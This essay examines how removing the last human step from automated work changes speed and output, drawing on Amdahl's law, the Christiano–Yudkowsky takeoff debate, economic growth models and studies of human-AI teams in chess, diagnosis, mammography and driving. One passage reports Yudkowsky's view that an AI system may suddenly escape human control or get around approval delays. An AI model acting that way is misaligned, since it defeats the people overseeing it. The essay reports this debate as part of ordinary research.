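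An exchange can pause trading for five minutes while people think, so it can use very fast programs and still fall back on slow human judgement when the rules fail. A crew under missile attack or a driver in the middle of a junction can't pause. In such work, people can use a machine's speed only in situations they have foreseen. In other situations, the machine would have to make the fresh judgement itself, and according to the uneven skills argument, machines often gain that ability last.

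## What happens when the last human step is removed?

Many jobs have a *required human step*, which a person must finish before the work can continue or anyone can use the result. For example, a doctor has to sign a prescription, and an editor has to approve an article. A machine can do the rest of the job at its own speed. As the machine gets faster, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time, so there is more to gain from removing it.

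### Amdahl's law

The formula for this comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest limits how fast the whole program can run.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time when people do all of it. A machine takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast. That part now takes *p*/*s*, while the human part still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

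*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A faster machine can shrink *p*/*s* almost to zero, but it doesn't change 1 − *p*, so the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). The limit is 2 times if machines do half the work, 10 times if they do 90% and 100 times if they do 99%.

Take a ten-hour job that includes one hour of judgement. If that hour stays human while a machine does the other nine hours' work 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours. If the machine then takes over the judgement at the same speed, the job takes 0.1 hours, or six minutes. Removing the person has made it 10.9 times faster. If the machine is only twice as fast as a person, the same change cuts the job from 5.5 hours to 5, which is 1.1 times faster. In general:

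jump when the person leaves = 1 + (1 − *p*)(*s* − 1)

In the driving example, the share of the machine's ability that reached the result (λ) stayed the same as the machine improved, so the size of the jump stayed the same too. Here λ falls as the machine gets faster. When the machine is twice as fast as a person, 91% of its speed reaches the finished job, but when it is 100 times as fast, only 9% does. Every improvement therefore makes the eventual jump larger.

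The size of the final speed-up also depends on the path to full automation. If a machine is 1,000 times as fast as people and takes over another 5% of the original work each year, going from 90% to 95% doubles the overall speed, from about 10 times the human speed to 20. The following year it takes over the last 5%, and the speed rises to 1,000 times. If the share left to people instead halves every year, the speed roughly doubles each year for several years, and automating the last of the work adds less than a factor of two. Some forecasters expect AI development to follow something like the first path, with its parts automated steadily and a sharp speed-up close to full automation.

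Amdahl's formula also takes the amount of human work as fixed, but a machine may reduce it. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* notes that an AI system with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could partly make up for slow experiments, since researchers would need fewer of them. In the ten-hour job, better preparation by the machine might let the person decide in 30 minutes. The job would then take 0.59 hours with the person still involved, and the jump from removing that person would be 5.9 times instead of 10.9.

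Some slow steps involve no human work. If half an hour of the ten hours is spent waiting for glue to dry, removing the person cuts the job from about 1.6 hours to 0.6, making it only 2.7 times faster.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects no sudden jump in output when people leave a process, because by then they will have been "modestly improving output rather than acting as a sharp bottleneck". This follows from his view that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse and nearly as useful. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

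Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to arrive abruptly and kill everyone, commented on the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued about it with Christiano. They spend little time on full automation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky replies that Christiano's sentence poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how programs displaced people at Go. He adds that the point has little bearing on his own view that economic growth will stay close to its usual rate until an AI system suddenly escapes human control.

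His more general complaint is that a gradual change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. The reaction dies away if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows without limit if each is 1.001 times the size. Christiano accepts that such feedback exists, but asks why AI should overtake human researchers only once it can double its own ability in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling took it a year, about as long as it takes them.

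### When the person is optional

How soon the person leaves depends on whether anyone is free to drop the human step. Suppose the machine can do all of the ten-hour job, including the judgement, but an hour of a person's time makes the result 5% better. The owner wants the most quality per hour.

At 1.5 times human speed, the machine needs 6 hours for its nine-tenths of the work. With the person's hour, the job takes 7 hours and has a quality of 1.05, or 0.15 per hour. Without the person, it takes 6.67 hours and has a quality of 1, which is also 0.15 per hour. The owner keeps the person below that speed but not above it, where the delay outweighs the added quality. The person therefore leaves when quality per hour is the same either way, so there is no jump, as Christiano says.

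Progress speeds up when the last human step is removed. Making the machine 10% faster raises quality per hour by about 8.5% while a person is involved and by the full 10% afterwards. Christiano told Yudkowsky to expect this sort of change when AI overtakes people, with output rising more steeply from the level it had already reached.

The more a person's hour improves the result, the longer the owner would keep them. If the hour made the result 50% better, the owner would keep them until the machine was six times as fast as a person. The hour would have to make the result 10.9 times as good for the owner to keep them until the machine was 100 times as fast.

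Now suppose that a rule requires the human hour until the machine reaches 100 times human speed, even though that hour still adds only 5%. When the rule ends, quality per hour rises 10.4 times, from 0.96 to 10. The machine and the person are the same as before, but the rule has made the owner keep the person long after the owner would have chosen to let them go.

Christiano conceded this in the exchange. He had predicted that AI would make people and AI together twice as productive at improving AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if everything in AI research sped up except the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole system, including any real bottlenecks, and that his prediction would fail if a human gatekeeper became the main bottleneck. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to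 speed up AI progress, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. So the two men disagree more about how much of the work will have gatekeepers than about the logic.

Yudkowsky thinks there are a great many delays that faster AI does not shorten. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so a program that designs one in an hour helps nobody while approval takes months. He expects such delays to last until an AI system is capable enough to get around them.

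### Why people stay

An owner who keeps a person on a step because the machine does it badly may still remove them before the machine can do it as well. At 100 times human speed, a machine working alone finishes 10.9 jobs in the time it takes to finish one with a person. An owner who cared only about quality per hour would therefore drop the person as soon as the machine's unaided work was worth 9% as much as the work they did together. That might be sensible for translating millions of product reviews, where readers will put up with mistakes, but it would be absurd for designing bridges, because eleven bad designs can't replace a good one. The large jump is therefore most likely in work with a minimum standard, where the machine's judgement has to be good enough before its speed is useful.

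People may also stay to check the machine. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes verification as the ultimate weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the execution, essential human oversight of the remaining 1% limits how fast the whole job can be done. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up would be at most 100 times. Oversight also takes up a larger share of the time as machines improve. If the machine is twice as fast as people, dropping a check that makes up 1% of the work saves about 1% of the time. If the machine is 1,000 times as fast, dropping the same check makes the work 11 times as fast, so a firm under pressure from competitors would have a strong reason to stop checking.

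The firm could also have a person check only some of the jobs. If a person judges one in ten of the ten-hour jobs and the machine judges the rest at 100 times human speed, the average time per job falls from 1.09 hours to about 0.2. Removing the remaining human checks then halves it to 0.1. The total gain is the same, but it comes in two stages, and it could come in many if the firm reduced the human checks more gradually. This only works if the firm can tolerate mistakes in the jobs no person checks, or if somebody can correct them later.

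### Weak links in the economy

A firm can finish more jobs a day by hiring more people to do a slow human step. Ten people can judge ten jobs at once, though each job still takes 1.09 hours. But a whole economy has a limited number of people, and economists have asked how fast it can grow while some of its work still depends on people.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one to invert.

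Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti turned this idea into a model of growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They assume that production needs every task in a fixed set, and that firms use either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ were 1 or more, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output.

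They begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks overnight and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share *c* of the economy's costs, total output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − *c*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − *c*), which is the limit in Amdahl's law. The table applies this formula to three cases. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, at a third.

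| Elasticity (σ) | Free software (2%) | Free cognitive labour, if a third of costs | Free cognitive labour, if half of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +700% |

These gains are small for infinite productivity, at least in the upper rows, but they depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in slides from January 2026, which gave a 50% gain from free cognitive labour. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, and the gain fell to just under 20%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a 19% gain from Jones's summer article, with cognitive labour at half of all inputs, which matches a σ of 0.2.

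The evidence for a low σ is indirect. Computers have become far cheaper and spread throughout the economy, but the computer industry still earns only a few per cent of US income. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted far more of their spending to it. The extreme case also assumes that workers stay in their current tasks. If computers did their cognitive work for free, those workers could move to the remaining tasks, and output would rise further.

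### Why growth speeds up slowly

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks of several industries and judge how far firms had automated each one by various dates, a procedure they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, halving the human share would take 41 years, and reducing it from 19% to 1% would take more than 170 years.

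Jones and Tonetti also find that switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines' productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines went on improving, the productivity of private business (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have grown 87% less by 2023.

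This extends Christiano's case of the optional person to a whole economy, and it depends on the same condition. Jones and Tonetti assume that costs change smoothly and that firms can switch to machines whenever it is profitable. If a law or a gap in machines' abilities kept people on a task until machines were far cheaper, the switch itself would bring a gain, and their result would not hold for that task.

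In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They compare this to a flywheel. Growth still speeds up slowly, because people get only about 0.5% better each year at the tasks they keep. The rest of the gain in what workers produce comes mainly from concentrating on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, each percentage point added to the yearly automation rate raises growth by about 1.4 points. To raise growth from 2% to 3%, machines would have to take over about 2.4% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%.

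In the March version, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but the infinity shows where nothing in the model limits growth. In a May 2026 talk, Jones gave somewhat faster figures, with growth reaching 13% in the computer scenario.

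If machines take over every task, growth explodes, but if 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the private-business scenario, national output looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so a forecaster could not use it to tell whether people would keep the last few tasks.

Even the explosion in the computer scenario does not happen in a single step. Growth rises through about 19% a year, the rate at which an economy doubles in four years, so the explosion would probably count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

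### Will AI keep to the historical pace?

The two scenarios differ mainly in how fast machines take over tasks. An approximate rule from Jones and Tonetti implies that growth eventually explodes, even if a shrinking set of tasks always needs people, when the automation rate starts above roughly 1.75% a year. Private business is just below that threshold at 1.7%, while the computer industry is at about 4%. A small error in ChatGPT's judgements could therefore change the model's distant future, though it would hardly change the next few decades. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a separate model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can also explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

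Critics expect AI to advance much faster than in either scenario. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI broke the old trend about a decade ago, when developers moved from programs built for one task to systems that can apply what they learn to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. The post predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It also argues that Jones and Tonetti's equations would give similar growth with the same dates, so the two sides disagree mostly about when robots will be able to do physical work.

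His evidence is stronger for computer work than for manual work. He points to the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and to many other tests of cognitive work, then predicts that physical tasks will follow. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some physical tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, along with some non-physical ones, such as negotiating a delicate business deal.

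Both sides expect something to remain scarce. Bayesian Investor suggests energy for the years after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the slow pace of political and organisational change. These would limit the gain from removing the last person, as the drying glue does in the ten-hour job.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different set of objections, about the structure of the model. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also doesn't treat AI that improves AI separately, because ideas about AI go into the same pool as every other idea. Coey was responding to the January version, but the March version makes the same assumptions. Coey admits that suggesting changes to these assumptions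 is much easier than building a model that includes them.

He also questions the assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes on each task. If they are, a better computer can help people only by taking over other tasks, so the model leaves out much of what people now use AI for. If machines can also make people more productive on the slow tasks, output will grow faster while people are still needed, and replacing them will add less.

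## Do people with computers do better than either alone?

AI Impacts concedes that a person with a computer is less efficient than a fully integrated system, but does not estimate by how much. Researchers have measured the loss in several kinds of work, and it varies widely. Some people improve on what the machine can do alone, while others get help from a machine much better than they are and still do hardly any better than they would without it.

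### Chess and Go

In freestyle chess, players may consult any program they like during a game. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the largest tournaments, a series of eight between 2005 and 2008. Regan, in *Human-Computer Complementarity*, reports that people coordinating chess programs did markedly better than those programs did on their own, even though IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

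The detailed figures from Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, are less one-sided. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a 2013 program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and nearly the same number by computers from the same years. When he ranked them by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, the teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams took slightly under half. The computers' lead on that measure came from one series of matches, which allowed more thinking time than the freestyle tournaments did. So λ, the share of the machine's ability that reaches the result, was close to 1, slightly above or below it depending on the measure.

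The human partner mostly decided which program to trust when several disagreed, and did not usually find better moves, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on an economics blog. The programs then became so strong that choosing between them no longer helped. Newer programs differ enough to make the choice worthwhile again, but another program now makes it. It is unclear when the human advantage ended. When Regan added programs from the five years after the last tournament, the freestyle teams still led in matching moves and were near parity on errors. In early 2024, the Marginal Revolution post described the human role as long obsolete.

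Chess therefore went much as AI Impacts would expect. Some of the world's best players competed with computer help in León, Spain, in 1998, so people used the machine's calculations for at least ten years before they had nothing to add. By then, removing the people made little difference to the quality of play. Freestyle games lasted an hour or more, which helped by giving people time to compare the programs' suggestions.

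Go had hardly any period in which a person with a computer did better than either alone. In 2014 the best programs still needed a head start of several stones against professionals, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Programs much weaker than a professional could give the professional little help, and within about two years they had become stronger. Yudkowsky cited Go as this sort of case against Christiano's view that people leave a process gradually.

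How long a partnership can last depends on how fast the machine improves. Suppose working together is worthwhile only while the machine is between half as good and twice as good as a person. That period lasts about 15 years if the machine improves by 10% a year, but only two years if it doubles every year, which may be too short for people to learn to use the machine. λ might have been as high in Go as in chess, but almost nobody had the chance to benefit. Go only weakly supports the uneven skills argument, because Go programs improved quickly as a whole and were not held back by one slow ability.

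### Beating the person and beating the machine

AI Impacts' reply requires only that people do better with a machine than without one. In the model, this means that λ is above *h*/*m*, the person's score divided by the machine's. Whether the person has a reason to stay depends on whether the team also beats the machine working alone. That happens only if λ is above 1, a case the model omits for simplicity.

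*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

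That average combines opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team scored 0.54 below the AI but 0.74 above unaided people. Adding those last two figures puts the AI's lead over unaided people at about 1.28, and the team gained 58% of that. The sum is rough because the spread of scores differs between comparisons. It suggests that when a machine takes over a task it already does better than people, somewhat more than half of the improvement will already have come from its earlier help.

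Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Dividing 69 by 73 gives a λ of 0.95, but this ratio is flattering because tossing a coin would score 50% on this task. A more informative measure is how much of the AI's 18-point lead over people the team kept, which was 14 points, or 78%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

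The type of task mattered too. Teams scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing from a fixed set of options. They scored 0.19 above it when creating something, such as a text or an image, though this could be chance because there were only 34 such results. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and then the person picked one. Creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI.

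Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely new experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked small samples. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested AI alone. In those, the teams fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, or 0.20 short without the outlying experiments.

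More capable AI has therefore not closed the gap between the team and its better member. It may even widen the gap, because teams gain on tasks where people are better than the AI but lose on tasks where the AI is better, and each improvement moves more tasks into the second group. The update covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the models in it are probably well behind those now in use.

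### Conversation and one-way advice

People working with a language model can do better than either alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone and then with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5% right, and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, to about 80%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, got only 39% alone but still raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying.

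Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and its explanation but could not discuss them. These people got only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working without it. People with the AI still outscored the AI alone on average, so λ was above 1. On the logical reasoning task, however, this lead did not generalize once the analysis accounted for the particular questions chosen.

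GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 29% of these questions wrong, so the people working with it had many errors to correct. They would have almost none to correct with a model that gets 98% right.

### Doctors with AI

Medical trials show much larger losses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an 18-point lead over the doctors without it, but the doctors who used it gained only 2 points. The trial was small, and its margin of error ranges from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, which would be nearly half the lead.

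The table compares this experiment with the others. All scores are percentages, and the team score for GPT-4o is the average for people alone plus the estimated gain.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | λ | Share of the machine's lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Bird photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 | 1.23 | machine had no lead |
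| Questions, with GPT-4o | 55.5 | 71 | about 80 | 1.12 | over 100% |
| Diagnosis, with GPT-4 | 74 | 92 | 76 | 0.83 | 11% |

A λ of 0.83 means that GPT-4 helped the doctors only slightly. They scored 74 without it, so a λ of 0.80 would have meant no gain. If GPT-4 had then taken over diagnosis in this experiment, the score would have risen almost as much as if the doctors had never used it.

The machines' lead over doctors has grown since then. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft announced a system in October 2026 that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. If doctors used that system no better than Goh's doctors used GPT-4, most of the improvement would come only when the system worked alone. Rules that require a doctor's decision could delay that further.

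In larger collections of studies, language models help doctors diagnose slightly better. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (*g*). They updated the analysis to June 2026 with 42 studies and found an improvement of 0.22, as summarised in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). Most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases.

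The size of the gain also depends on what tools doctors already had. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer and colleagues asked 82 doctors to diagnose difficult rheumatology cases. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), those who consulted an AI system went from 22% correct to 33%, while those who used ordinary search tools went from 23% to 35%. The AI improved accuracy no more than search did, but it cut the time per case from 206 seconds to 94. λ can therefore be near zero for accuracy and well above zero for speed in the same task, if the machine helps by saving the person some reading.

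Less experienced doctors gain more from AI help. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, AI help raised the share of correct decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists, while experts gained little. The model predicts this pattern because the aid lifts everyone below λ*m* to about the same level and does nothing for people already above it.

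### How people lose the machine's advantage

People can reject good advice, which researchers call *under-reliance*, or accept bad advice, which they call *over-reliance*. Suppose the machine is right with probability *q*. The person rejects correct advice with probability *u*, and spots and corrects wrong advice with probability *c*. The team is then right with probability:

*q*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *q*)*c*

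The person improves on the machine only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. This requires (1 − *q*)*c* > *qu*, where *q* is the machine's accuracy, *c* is the share of bad advice the person corrects, and *u* is the share of good advice they wrongly reject. Suppose a person wrongly rejects 5% of good advice and corrects 30% of bad advice. If the machine is right 70% of the time, the team is right 75.5% of the time. At about 86% machine accuracy, the person makes no difference, and at 98%, the team is right only 93.7% of the time. The person is as careful as before, but a more accurate machine leaves them more correct answers to wrongly reject and fewer mistakes to fix.

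In that last case λ is 0.96, and removing the person would raise accuracy by less than 5%. But it would cut mistakes by about two thirds, from the team's 6.3 in a hundred to the machine's 2. For a patient, the number of mistakes is probably the better measure, and by that measure removing the person is a large jump even though the team is only slightly less accurate than the machine.

A trial in Kenya recorded how often clinicians rejected advice in real consultations. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without being fully qualified doctors, an AI system that reviewed their notes and raised alerts. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, most of them definitely rather than probably. The clinicians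 followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought 716 of these responses were unjustified. Only 82 alerts were not rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice.

Even so, reviewers were more likely to approve of clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans when the clinicians had the AI. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that Agweyu and colleagues could not distinguish from chance after adjusting for clinic and clinician. Failures were rare, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it gives no value for λ.

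People can also rely on the AI too much, which explains why people in the one-way experiment did worse than unaided people whenever the AI was wrong. Telling people to trust the AI more would lead them to reject fewer of its right answers but accept more of its wrong ones, so they have to learn when to trust it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that few of the experiments told people whether their answers had been right. Teams tended to beat both members when people got this feedback together with the AI's explanations. Teams that got explanations without feedback tended to do worse than their better member, perhaps because a fluent explanation can persuade people even when the answer is wrong.

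The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), an experiment on radiology cases, it greatly affected how much doctors' accuracy improved. A model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance.

Some people are better at working with AI than others, and Riedl and Weidmann found that this ability overlaps only partly with being good at the task. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had and what it still needed got better answers from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. λ therefore depends partly on skill, and it could rise with practice even if the AI didn't change. When AI is changing quickly, though, people may have to relearn when to trust it with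 each new version.

Checking also takes time, even if every judgement is correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only three studies that measured time, and overall they showed no saving. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the AI. Programmers also lose time reviewing AI-written code, while drivers who supervise a car have the different problem of staying attentive when there is usually nothing to correct.

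### Dividing the work

Much of this loss comes from asking a person to judge every piece of the AI's advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the experiments differed in other ways too. Breast cancer screening offers a large test. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and AI can do some of that reading.

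The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

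*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that radiologists missed, occurred in 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, although that difference could be chance. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Radiologists with AI therefore did better than radiologists without it. The trial did not test AI alone, but AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that in an earlier Swedish study, AI alone and AI paired with one radiologist each did about as well as two radiologists.

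Another trial went further and left most examinations to the AI alone. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI marked 19,917 of 31,301 examinations as normal, and no radiologist looked at them. Two radiologists read each of the rest with AI support, which required 22,768 readings instead of 62,602. The new procedure found about 15% more cancers, but Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* notes that nearly 15% more women were also called back for further tests. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been found because women were called back more readily.

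Ordinary double reading takes two human readings per mammogram, the MASAI procedure about 1.1, and the later procedure about 0.7. The number could fall to zero in further steps like these, as radiologists hand over the next-easiest group of images to AI. If AI alone is already about as accurate as two radiologists, the last step should barely change the number of cancers found. But the remaining images would no longer have to wait for a human reading, and by Amdahl's law that could make the process much faster.

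People and AI can also work separately and then combine their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled independent diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and machines made different mistakes. Nobody had to decide whether to believe the AI, so λ could exceed 1 even though the people were not especially good at using advice. But each case needs at least one full human diagnosis, and often several, so this method loses nearly all of the machine's speed.

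Letting machines read the images would not replace the radiologist either. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, counts 26 other tasks in the job, including comforting a worried patient and planning care with other doctors. He and his colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Their study predates the recent language models, but it explains how machines could take over reading mammograms completely while radiologists continued to help with the rest of a patient's care.

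## What does driving show?

AI Impacts expected no jump in navigation, but under the uneven skills argument there should be one in bicycle safety. Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to test both predictions.

In Britain, computers began helping drivers navigate before they replaced them. In a 2026 survey of British motorists, 90% used satellite navigation or an app for most trips. At that time Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, was still planning its London service. When the service opens, its cars will follow much the same kind of computed route as the drivers around them.

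### Braking and steering aids

Emergency braking is the one case in which a driver can benefit from a computer's speed, and crash records show how much it helps. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres a second, so it travels 20 metres before the brakes come on if a driver takes a second and a half to react, but less than three if a computer reacts in a fifth of a second.

The largest measurement of the benefit is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. The study compares crashes that the equipment should prevent with crashes it should not affect, so it needs no mileage figures. If cars without emergency braking run into the vehicle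 ahead 100 times for every 100 unrelated crashes, and cars with it do so 51 times, the braking has prevented 49% of collisions with the vehicle ahead.

PARTS found that emergency braking prevented 49% of crashes in which a car ran into the back of another, and 55% of those with moderate or worse injuries. The overall figure rose from 44% in the earlier generations to 53% in the newer ones while people were still driving.

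Warnings alone help less than warnings combined with automatic control. Every car with emergency braking in the PARTS data also had a collision warning, so the 49% covers both, but lane systems can be compared with and without automatic steering. Cars that only warned a drifting driver did not run off the road significantly less often than cars with no lane system. Cars that also steered back into the lane had 5.3% fewer such crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries.

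Emergency braking systems prevent a smaller share of crashes in real traffic than in simulations. *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, a 2021 review, found that they prevented 40% to 72% of the relevant crashes in simulations, but 27% to 46% according to statistics from real traffic. The simulations assume ideal conditions, while results in real traffic also depend on the road, how people drive and how often they use the system.

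### Cyclists and pedestrians

Emergency braking helps people outside the car much less. In the PARTS data, versions that detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only 8.5%. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024), crash risk in Sweden fell by 8% with pedestrian detection and by 21% with cyclist detection.

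Darkness explains part of the shortfall. The Swedish figures come from Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall's *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems*, which found that the cyclist systems worked mainly in daylight and twilight, and that neither kind made any difference in the dark. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that recent systems tested by AAA, the American motoring organisation, failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark. In some cases high-visibility clothing made detection less likely. Most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when these systems work least well.

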